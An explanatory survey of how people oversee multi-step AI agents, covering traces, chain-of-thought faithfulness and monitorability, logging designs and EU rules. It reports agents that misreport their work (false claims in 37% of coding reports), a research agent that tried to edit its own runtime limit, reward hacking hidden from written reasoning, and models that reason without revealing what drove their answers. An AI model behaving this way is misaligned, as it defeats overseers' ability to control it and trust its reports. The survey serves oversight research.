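# Overseeing multi-step AI agents: the problems of opacity, variability and speed, and the designs that address them

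## What it takes to oversee an agent that works in many steps

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it judges the task done. Companies use agents to write and test code, screen job applications, process invoices and answer customers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor an automated system, validate what it does, intervene in it or override it. Agents are hard to oversee because their work is difficult to inspect (opacity), they do not behave the same way each time (variability), and they act faster than people can respond (speed).

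A *step* is one turn of the loop, in which the model decides, acts and receives a result. A *run* is one attempt at a task, from instruction to finish. A *trace* is the stored record of a run's tool calls, results, messages and any reasoning the model wrote out.

### From instruction to action

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the loop for programmers who build on it. The model first receives the user's instruction, descriptions of the tools it may call, and the conversation so far. It then writes text, requests a tool call, or does both. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the model responds again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool call.

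In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks the model to fix the failing tests in a program. In the first step, the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth step is only text, a report that the bug is gone. Unless someone has set up a permission check, no person takes part between the instruction and that report.

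In a multi-step agent, the result of each step shapes the next decision. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the company's coding agent, Codex, adds every tool result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the user sees one closing message. A long run can also exceed the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness then replaces the older history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the run may be lost. By the last steps, the model may no longer have the user's original wording.

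A model without tools can only reply with text, so a wrong answer changes nothing until a person acts on it. An agent's output also includes whatever its tools have changed. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has edited on the user's machine, and that its closing message only signals that it has finished. Zhu and Cai's 2026 review, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describes this change as a move from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention.

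The overseer's job has grown. Mitchell and colleagues recount that with older systems, it meant checking a single output, such as a risk score. Chatbots produce long, open-ended text that often has no one correct version to check against. Agents also take many intermediate actions, faster than the user can meaningfully review them.

### A run of 40 steps

In a hypothetical case, a retailer asks an agent to remove duplicate customer accounts from its database, and the run takes 40 steps. In the first five, the agent examines the database's structure and some sample records. At step 6 it chooses a rule for what counts as a duplicate, because the instruction did not give one. The rule could be a shared e-mail address, a shared name and postcode, or some mixture of these. Over the next 24 steps the agent applies its rule, groups the matching accounts and decides which account in each group to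 keep. From step 31 it deletes 600 accounts at five a second, which takes two minutes. The agent finishes by sending a short message to the employee who asked for the work.

A chatbot given the same request would have suggested a rule, and the employee would have had to judge the suggestion and then do the deleting or arrange for it. The agent makes that judgement and does the deleting in one run. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) distinguish two things that a user delegates to an agent: action, which is carrying out the task (here, the deletions), and discretion, which is judging which procedure to follow (here, the choice at step 6). They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does, and they expect failures both when the goal is turned into a plan and when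 the plan is turned into actions.

### Four components of effective oversight

Passi and Singh argue that a person can oversee an agent effectively only under four conditions:

- *Knowledge*: an adequate understanding of what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- *Observation*: a sufficient view of what the system is doing, including its intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its final output.
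- *Control*: a meaningful say over how the system works, for instance by limiting its tools and data or by forbidding some courses of action.
- *Intervention*: the ability to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the system in time, before errors compound.

Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Yet in the agent products that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, but neglected knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easy to add, while a usable account of what an agent has done takes a long time to design.

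The four components can apply at different times. Before a run, the user can steer the agent by setting permissions, supplying context or revising the plan. During the run, someone can monitor it, and afterwards someone can audit the output and the trace. The retailer could write the matching rule into its instruction, watch for the agent's choice at step 6, or inspect the accounts after the run, and the employee would have different work to do in each case.

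A parallel framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), covers more fully than the four components whether the overseer is able to act, which takes authority and willingness as well as skill, and whether a suitable intervention is available. An employee may see that a run has gone wrong and know how to stop it, but lack the access rights or hesitate to take the blame for the delay. Passi and Singh similarly recommend that organisations give whoever is responsible for oversight the time, training and authority to do it.

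### The laboratory

Some of the evidence for the framework comes from a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, do ordinary laboratory work. They turn parts of that work into repeatable tasks, run agents on them under fixed conditions, and then study the outputs, traces and failures.

In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small LED light on and with it off. The laboratory normally computes an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent's final figures fell within the team's tolerance, so it would have passed on the figures alone. When the researchers reviewed how it had worked, they found that it had skipped the per-fly averages and let one heavily labelled fly stand in for the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close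 to the group's mean speed. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", according to the notes on meetings with the lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo.

In another task, the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (the leg on the ground) or swing (the leg in the air). Tracking software supplies the position of each leg tip in every video frame. The agent must calculate velocity from position, smooth it, apply a cutoff, and keep only the frames that a separate file marks as walking. Ryo does a quick check by looking at a plot of the left and right legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, an earlier step went wrong. But the plot can miss an indexing error. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one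 frame, even though the code runs without errors and the lines still alternate.

The team also argued about how much of the method to put into the instruction. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would be weak evidence of what the agent could do. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but used more tokens, the units of text that determine what a run costs, with the maximal one. Ryo had expected the minimal prompt to produce more output. The retailer can likewise spell out the matching rule and everything else that might matter, or let the agent work things out and then find out what it decided.

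These episodes come from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh do not report how often each kind of error occurred. Still, the fly case shows that someone who checks only final numbers can approve work done by an unacceptable method. The fieldwork supports the claims about knowledge and observation better than the claim about timely intervention, because the team ran its agents first and examined the results later, so nobody had to stop an agent under time pressure.

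### Where the three properties do their damage

Variability in an agent's behavior limits what an overseer can know about it, because that knowledge is largely a forecast based on what the agent has done before. The laboratory team distinguished between whether an agent succeeds when the task is reworded and whether it succeeds again when nothing changes. On the second question, Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of agents on service tasks, which showed that a system that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it must succeed every time.

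They also argue that behaviour belongs to a whole configured system, which they write as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates the task. Changing the commands available to the agent can change the outcome even if the model stays the same. An employee who has watched an agent tidy one database has therefore learned only how that agent behaves with those tools and that data. Testing in advance can't cover everything an agent might do, because builders make agents flexible on purpose and, as Mitchell and colleagues note, nobody can list every possible sequence of actions beforehand. Thorough tests of many-step behaviour also cost far more than tests of single answers.

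Opacity undermines observation. The proxy fly is the plainest case, since the output looked the same as it would have if the agent had followed the proper method, and only people who knew the method and went back over the work could tell the difference. Mitchell and colleagues add that many agents combine several model-driven roles, such as a planner, an executor and an evaluator, and that the exchange between them can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. (Passi is an author of both works, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between strangers would.)

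An agent's speed makes it hard to intervene in time. A wrong assumption in an early step carries into every later one, and the overseer has to find it while the agent is still working. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, cautions that traditional emergency tools such as kill switches and rollbacks may be ineffective for agents, and that consequential actions may be irreversible. It also acknowledges that oversight costs money and reduces the autonomy that makes an agent worth deploying.

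Control is less directly affected, because users set most controls before the run begins. But it still depends on knowledge, since people forbid the actions they can foresee. Passi and Singh describe a case from the company Sakana AI, whose system The AI Scientist automates research. Users could cap an experiment's running time. When experiments exceeded the cap in testing, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, though the developers wanted it to make the experiment faster. If an agent can rewrite a limit, setting that limit gives the user much less control than it appears to.

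### What Article 14 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

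- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation so as to detect and address anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

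The measures must also match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. The list covers most of Passi and Singh's framework, with knowledge and observation in the first item and intervention in the last two. It leaves out time, as it sets no standard for how quickly an overseer must be able to notice a problem or stop it. A regulator could perhaps infer such a standard from the word "effectively", or from the requirement that measures match the system's level of autonomy.

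Article 14 does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. The lawmakers cited delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

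The Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which predates the final amendment, argues that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk. One that answers customers and processes refunds ordinarily has only lighter duties, such as transparency, but it becomes high-risk if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions. On that reasoning, the retailer's agent would probably fall outside Article 14, and the retailer would largely decide for itself how closely to watch the agent's 40 steps.

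Where the article does apply, its effect will depend largely on how authorities test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical evaluations of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button, but it takes a trial with the system and the people in charge of it to find out whether they would press the button in time.

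## Why a long record of steps is hard to inspect

After a run, the main evidence of what the agent did is its trace. An overseer with enough time could in principle read it and find out what happened. Four things get in the way:

- The trace may be too long for anyone to read.
- It may lack the facts that matter, because a company hid them, software summarised them away or nothing recorded them.
- The model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its actions.
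- The step that caused a failure may come long before the step where the failure shows.

More reading time helps with a long trace. It does nothing for someone whose trace lacks the crucial fact or contains a false explanation.

### The cost of reading everything

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how long it takes people to diagnose a failure from its log. Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours looking for the causes of 184 failures in systems where several agents share a task. That averages a little under half an hour per failure. If an agent had used a web browser, the expert had to go through its browsing history and visit the sites, besides reading the log, to tell whether a page lacked the information or the agent had missed it. For one set of test questions, the logs were so long and complex that the team annotated only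 a random sample of 30.

At that rate, one person could get through about 17 runs in an eight-hour day. The experts also knew that every run they were given had failed. Someone overseeing an agent in use doesn't know which runs have failed, so they have to read the successful ones too or find a way to choose which runs to read.

Software can shorten the trace for the engineer. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system of three agents that converts long traces into a compact format, diagnoses problems and writes a report. Its developers acknowledge that the quality of the analysis depends on the underlying language models, especially in complex coding and specialised fields, and that the reports suit only a moderate number of runs at a time. The engineer has less to read but must rely on a model to select what to keep. In the duplicate-accounts run, a condensed trace would surely mention that the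 agent deleted 600 accounts, but it would include the matching rule from step 6 only if the summarising model treated it as a decision worth reporting.

### What the trace leaves out

The trace may also be missing information. If the harness stores only a summary of a long run's early history, the original is lost. Other facts are never recorded. If the retailer's database tool responds to each deletion only by confirming that it removed one row, the trace lists 600 deletions but has no copy of the deleted accounts. An employee then can't compare two accounts to check whether they belonged to the same person. Web research has a similar gap, because a page may change between the agent's visit and the investigator's.

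The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, interviewed 25 experts for its May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* The report lists four kinds of evidence about a model's behaviour: its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works), its chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer or action), its external actions, and its messages to other agents. An ordinary trace covers the actions and perhaps some of the chain of thought. The company that runs a commercial model keeps the activations and decides whether customers see the full chain of thought, a summary or nothing.

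Even basic facts about agent products can be hard to establish, such as who develops the most influential agents and in which fields people use them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) was compiled to fill such gaps. It documents 30 widely used products under six headings, including autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety.

In latent chain-of-thought methods, a model reasons using a small number of internal numerical states instead of written words. This takes less computation but leaves nothing for a person to read. It also affects monitors, which are programs, usually a second language model, that review a model's reasoning or actions. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether monitors could tell that a model had relied on a hint in its question. When there was no text to read, the monitors needed some other access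 to the model, such as its activations or a translation of the latent states back into words.

On mathematics and question-answering tasks, the results depended more on the kind of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. That is fairly good news for a developer, who has full access. But the retailer has no access, so it would lose the only reasoning it could read if latent reasoning replaced written reasoning. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether that will happen.

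### How an early mistake stays out of sight

Suppose that at step 6 the retailer's agent decides that two accounts are duplicates if they share an e-mail address. The sample records contain no counterexample, but some customers do share an address, such as couples with one inbox or staff at a small firm who order through its office e-mail account. From step 7 onwards, the agent applies its rule correctly. It groups the accounts, keeps the most recently used one in each group and, from step 31, deletes the rest. In its closing message, the agent reports removing 600 duplicates, and 600 accounts are gone from the database. The first sign of the error comes days later, when a customer cannot log in.

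The employee investigating the missing account first finds the step that deleted it. That step looks fine, because the account was on the list of duplicates. The step that put it on the list also looks fine, because the two addresses match. Each step follows correctly from the one before, so the employee has to work back through about 25 of them to reach the routine-looking choice that led to the deletion.

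Zhang and colleagues define a root cause formally. They write a run as a sequence of states and actions, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), and set Z(τ) = 1 if the run fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is a *decisive error* if replacing that action with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps unchanged and letting the later steps adjust, makes the failed run succeed. A run can contain several decisive errors, and they treat the earliest as the cause.

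In the retailer's case, a better rule at step 6 would have saved the accounts. Rechecking the groups at step 31, instead of making the first deletion, might also have saved them. Both steps could then qualify, but under the definition step 6 is the one that counts because it came first.

The definition relies on a comparison with a run that never took place, so the experts had to judge from the logs what would have happened if a step had been corrected. They marked 15% to 30% of their annotations as uncertain before discussing them. The definition also applies only to runs that fail. If the laboratory run with the proxy fly is judged only on its figures, it does not count as a failure (Z = 0) and so contains no decisive error.

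### Tests of finding the faulty step

Models read much faster than people, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could do the searching. Their dataset, Who&When, contains the 184 failures and the experts' verdicts on them. The failures come from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated all but one of these, and the exception, Magentic-One, is a general-purpose system that its developers designed by hand. The team tried three methods:

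- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log, then names the responsible agent and the decisive step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The best score was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the Magentic-One logs, no method found the step more than 8.77% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Only the step scores matter to someone who oversees a single agent, as the retailer does, because the responsible agent is already known.

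Programmers use binary search to find faults in ordinary software, where they can check at the midpoint whether something has already gone wrong. A model with only a log has to judge this by reading, which is harder. Halfway through the retailer's run, at step 20, the groups of accounts would look tidy, so the model could conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

A second dataset from the same month, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), covers single agents as well as teams. It contains 148 traces of agents that researched questions on the web or fixed bugs in software. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace. The errors include invented tool results, badly chosen tools, repeated calls and drift away from the goal. The models tested had to give both the type and the location of the errors, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored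 11%. Some traces were too long for a model to process at once.

The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because Who&When tests for one decisive step, while TRAIL tests for errors of every kind, including many that did no lasting harm. The TRAIL team also tried to provoke mistakes by giving its bug-fixing agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, so everyday traces may contain fewer errors.

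Both scores come from models that date from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so neither score shows what a model can do today. *TraceSIR* is more recent, but it tests the quality of diagnostic reports, not whether a model names the right step. Stronger models will not make the answer key more certain. Experts were initially unsure about up to 30% of their own verdicts, so some disagreements between a model and the key will be matters of judgement.

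### When the stated reasoning is wrong

An investigator who reaches step 6 may find that the agent explained its choice: "Each customer has a unique e-mail address, so I will match on that." The explanation is plausible and the investigator can dispute it, but it may not be what led to the choice. The agent may have chosen the e-mail column because it was the first one in the table. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the behaviour.

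Some mismatches between what an agent says and what it does are easy to see by comparing the two. In one trace from Deshpande and colleagues, the agent wrote that it would now call its search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. A problem is harder to see when the action matches the words but something else produced both.

Researchers cannot directly observe what produced an answer, so they often plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports such experiments. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites that work and a 2023 study as evidence that hints can change answers without being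 mentioned in the reasoning. It argues that better monitors alone won't solve the problem, because the reasoning text itself has to contain more of what decided the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning using standard test questions with no planted hints. This answers the possible objection that planted hints are artificial and reveal little about ordinary use. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. For example, a model may answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. At least one of its arguments is then wrong, and a bias towards "yes" may explain both answers better than either argument does. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful in this study,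 though not entirely so.

A third method is to edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the earlier experiments, describes how researchers cut a Claude model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the final answer stays the same despite these edits, the text probably did not produce it. The review also cites evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so an overseer can't apply one faithfulness score to every job.

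### Does it help if the model needs to write?

One hope is that a chain of thought is informative when the model can't reach its answer without it, because the working should then appear in the text. If the model already has the answer, its written reasoning may be a rationalisation.

Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports evidence for this from eleven models. The models readily followed simple hints, even incorrect ones. When they had to calculate something to use a hint, they wrote out the calculation.

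*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and distinguishes three levels of how necessary the chain of thought is. Monitoring failed in some cases at every level, including where the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer.

The two results are compatible because a model may need to write down one part of its reasoning and still leave out the part that interests the overseer. The retailer's agent might have to list the matching accounts to keep track of them, which would leave a full record of the matching, but it would not need to write down why it chose e-mail addresses.

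Training can also change what a model writes. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a measurement from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. It looked for reward hacking, earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Over the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of reward hacks with no sign in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

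In a comparable run where the chains of thought were no longer visible to the training process, the rate of such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the decline. An overseer who saw only the first run's chains of thought would have concluded that the model was behaving better, when it was behaving worse.

### Why an unfaithful account is still evidence

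An overseer can learn from a model's reasoning even when it is incomplete. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This differs from faithfulness. An unfaithful chain of thought, which misdescribes how the model reached its decision, can still mention the file the model was about to delete. *Lie to Me* cites work showing the reverse, in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

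Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the idea precise with mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a chain of thought C and an output Y, it is

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the reasoning and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If I(C; Y) is zero, the reasoning carries no information about the output and no monitor can learn anything from it. A value above zero is necessary for monitoring, but Anwar and colleagues show that it is not sufficient. The monitor must also be able to extract the information, and may fail to.

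A made-up example shows how an incomplete account of an agent's reasoning can still be useful. Suppose an agent uses a harmful matching rule in 10% of its runs, and its reasoning contains a recognisable warning sign in 60% of those runs and 5% of the harmless ones. If the overseer sees the warning sign, the chance that the run used the harmful rule rises from 10% to 57%. If the sign is absent, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. The overseer can therefore use the sign to decide which runs to inspect first, even though it is missing from 40% of the harmful runs. Its absence is much weaker evidence that a run was safe.

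*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. The most advanced models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. Longer reasoning therefore gives a person more to read, but it can also give an automated monitor more useful information.

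*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by a large group of researchers, takes roughly this position. It argues that chain-of-thought monitoring, like every known oversight method, misses some misbehaviour, and that developers should invest in it alongside other safety measures. It also warns that the method may be fragile.

### Whether written reasoning will stay informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) studies what might erode monitorability. It tracks two abilities as indirect measures. *No-CoT capability* is how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and *CoT controllability* is how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. A model with high no-CoT capability has less need to write out its reasoning, and if its CoT controllability is high, an overseer has less reason to trust what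 it does write.

Different stages of development affect no-CoT capability and controllability. No-CoT capability improves as the base model, the version before any training for conversation or agent work, gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of text prediction is perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Some architectural changes also improve no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can increase controllability, and so can training on text that other models wrote.

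This is awkward for developers because lower perplexity is one of their main goals. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence of the same link between perplexity and silent reasoning and calls on all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable, but it calls its two measures imperfect. Both measure what a model can do, and a model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out in everyday work. An overseer would want to know how often the model writes out its reasoning on real tasks.

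More direct tests support the same conclusion. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which says the model showed lower monitorability than earlier models in OpenAI's standard evaluations, meaning that its chain of thought contained less incriminating information when it misbehaved. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

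Such a decline can go unnoticed if nobody measures it. AISI warned of this in May 2026, noting that developers do not routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to have more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not yet exist.

Customers are in a worse position than developers because they depend on what the companies publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to chains of thought and disclose four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought improves detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

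## Designs that make an agent's work easier to check

Several designs give an overseer better evidence than the agent's final message, but they differ in how much the overseer must still trust the agent. A log that the retailer's database keeps requires no trust in the agent, while written reasoning requires a great deal because the model alone produces it. In the duplicate-accounts run, the agent mistakenly treated any two customers with the same e-mail address as one person, and each design would expose a different part of that mistake.

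### Logs that the agent does not write

The harness that runs the agent normally produces the trace. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, inspected 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents use a simple log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite.

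Records can have gaps even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a model's reply if it contains more than one tool call. It then asks for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, it dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19, but every record looked complete.

A common safeguard for records is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code computed from the entry before, so that any later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a reply from its record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified all 28 records, because it can detect changes made to a record afterwards but not whether the record was false from the start.

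One remedy is to keep a second record of the agent's run. A test environment kept its own ledger of what passed between harness and model, and a program compared it with the harness's record, treating anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication. In one test, with the rules fixed beforehand, this caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. Readers who had only the harness's record did much worse. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, and panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so records of longer and messier work may be harder to reconcile.

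Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that supporting a claim about all of an agent's actions requires some independent record. Suppose an agent sends two authorised e-mails and logs both. If it had also sent an unauthorised e-mail and left it out, the log would be identical, so someone who reads only the log cannot tell whether every e-mail was authorised. One proven violation would refute the claim, but supporting it takes independent evidence that would have exposed any violation.

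If the retailer's database logs every deletion with a copy of the deleted row, the employee can confirm that 600 accounts are gone and look for pairs with the same e-mail address but different names. If the agent matched accounts by querying the database, the log also includes the query, which names the e-mail column. If the agent matched them in its own script, the log shows only the reads and deletions. In both cases, the employee must already suspect the matching rule, because nothing in the log marks step 6 as a choice.

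Zhao and colleagues would have the retailer specify four things before anyone opens the log: the policy, the actions and period it covers, which records count and who writes them, and how to decide whether the agent complied. The claim "The agent deleted only duplicates" doesn't meet the first requirement, because the retailer never defined a duplicate.

### Identifiers, monitoring and activity logs

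Someone has to keep these outside records. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, look mainly to deployers, the companies that run agents for users and can see everything that goes in and out. The providers of the tools that agents call can help as well. The paper assesses three measures:

- *Agent identifiers* show that an agent is involved in an interaction, and sometimes which agent. An identifier could be a watermark on an image or a label on a request to a bank. It can carry further information, such as the agent's permissions, its safety test results and the people responsible for it.
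- *Real-time monitoring* flags or blocks problematic behaviour as it happens. It suits clear rules, such as a limit on spending, because the decision has to be immediate. Nobody needs to store the activity afterwards.
- *Activity logs* keep some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation, in anything from brief summaries to full detail.

If the retailer's agent shares a login with the staff, an identifier would show that the agent, not an employee, deleted the accounts. A monitor with a limit on bulk deletions would raise a flag at step 31 but give no information about the rule. A detailed activity log would probably include the rule.

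These measures reduce privacy. As people hand more tasks to agents, records of what the agents do reveal more about those people. A deployer that sees everything is well placed to abuse this information, as is a government that can compel the deployer to share it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain the task, the reasoning and personal data the agent retrieved, which makes the log a valuable target for thieves. The retailer's log would have this problem because it would keep a copy of every deleted account, including personal data that the deletion was supposed to remove.

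Chan and colleagues suggest collecting information in proportion to the risk, and releasing user-identifying records only to someone who shows a compelling need. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post that summarises the paper, Chan adds that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a tool, without knowing what it sent or received. People can avoid deployers by running agents on their own hardware. Banks and other services could refuse agents without identifiers, but users might then depend on a few approved companies.

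Since 2024, rule-makers have begun to address logging and identification, but most of this has not yet been put into practice. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow events to be recorded automatically, from the same postponed dates as Article 14. Zhao and colleagues note that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, covers agent identity and would require tamper-evident audit records, but creates no legal duty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to log tool calls, results and reasoning, including rejected plans. The audit by Dai and colleagues suggests that the frameworks people use to build agents do not yet provide independent records.

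### Checking the result instead of explaining the model

Even with a perfect log, someone must still judge whether the agent's actions were right. In a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Lu and Ding propose judging them against criteria from outside the model. They distinguish an explanation that matches the model's internal workings from one that matches stated criteria and expert understanding, and argue that the second kind is enough for meaningful oversight and often preferable. On this view, the retailer needs to know whether the agent merged accounts that belong to different people, but not why the model preferred the e-mail column.

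The proposal relies on some work being easier to check than to do. Zhu and Cai find that checks are strongest when the facts are in structured form, such as database fields, test results and transaction receipts. Checks are weak for goals that no single test can capture, such as making a document accurate or treating a person fairly.

Completeness is also hard to check. The employee can quickly compare a deleted account with the one the agent kept and see that the names differ. But to confirm that the agent found every duplicate, the employee would have to search the whole database again, which is the job the retailer gave the agent.

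Sampling makes the easy kind of check even quicker. If 30 of the 600 deletions (5%) were wrong, an employee who compared 50 randomly chosen pairs would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one error. If only six were wrong, the chance would fall to about 41%. These figures hold only if the employee can recognise an error on sight, but sometimes only the customer would know whether two accounts belong to the same person.

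Someone must also think of the right criterion. A rule that merged accounts must have the same surname would catch the mistake of merging the accounts of colleagues who order through an office address, but would miss it for a married couple who share an inbox and a surname. A check on the result can also miss a bad method. It would have done so in the fly laboratory, where the agent's figures fell within tolerance although it had skipped the proper averaging. Zhu and Cai warn that an agent may pass the test without achieving the goal, or alter what is being tested. They also advise against using the model that did the work as the only judge, because it is likely to repeat its own errors.

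Software can apply far more criteria than a person can. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues built a small model that marks each written criterion as satisfied, violated or inapplicable (*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, 2026). It can check 1,000 criteria against about 4,000 tokens of text in under two seconds. Real traces can be much longer than 4,000 tokens, and the model can only apply criteria that somebody has written.

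### Comparing the agent's report with the record

Most users start from the agent's report, so checking the report's claims fits how they already work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the traces that preceded them. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the trace supported.

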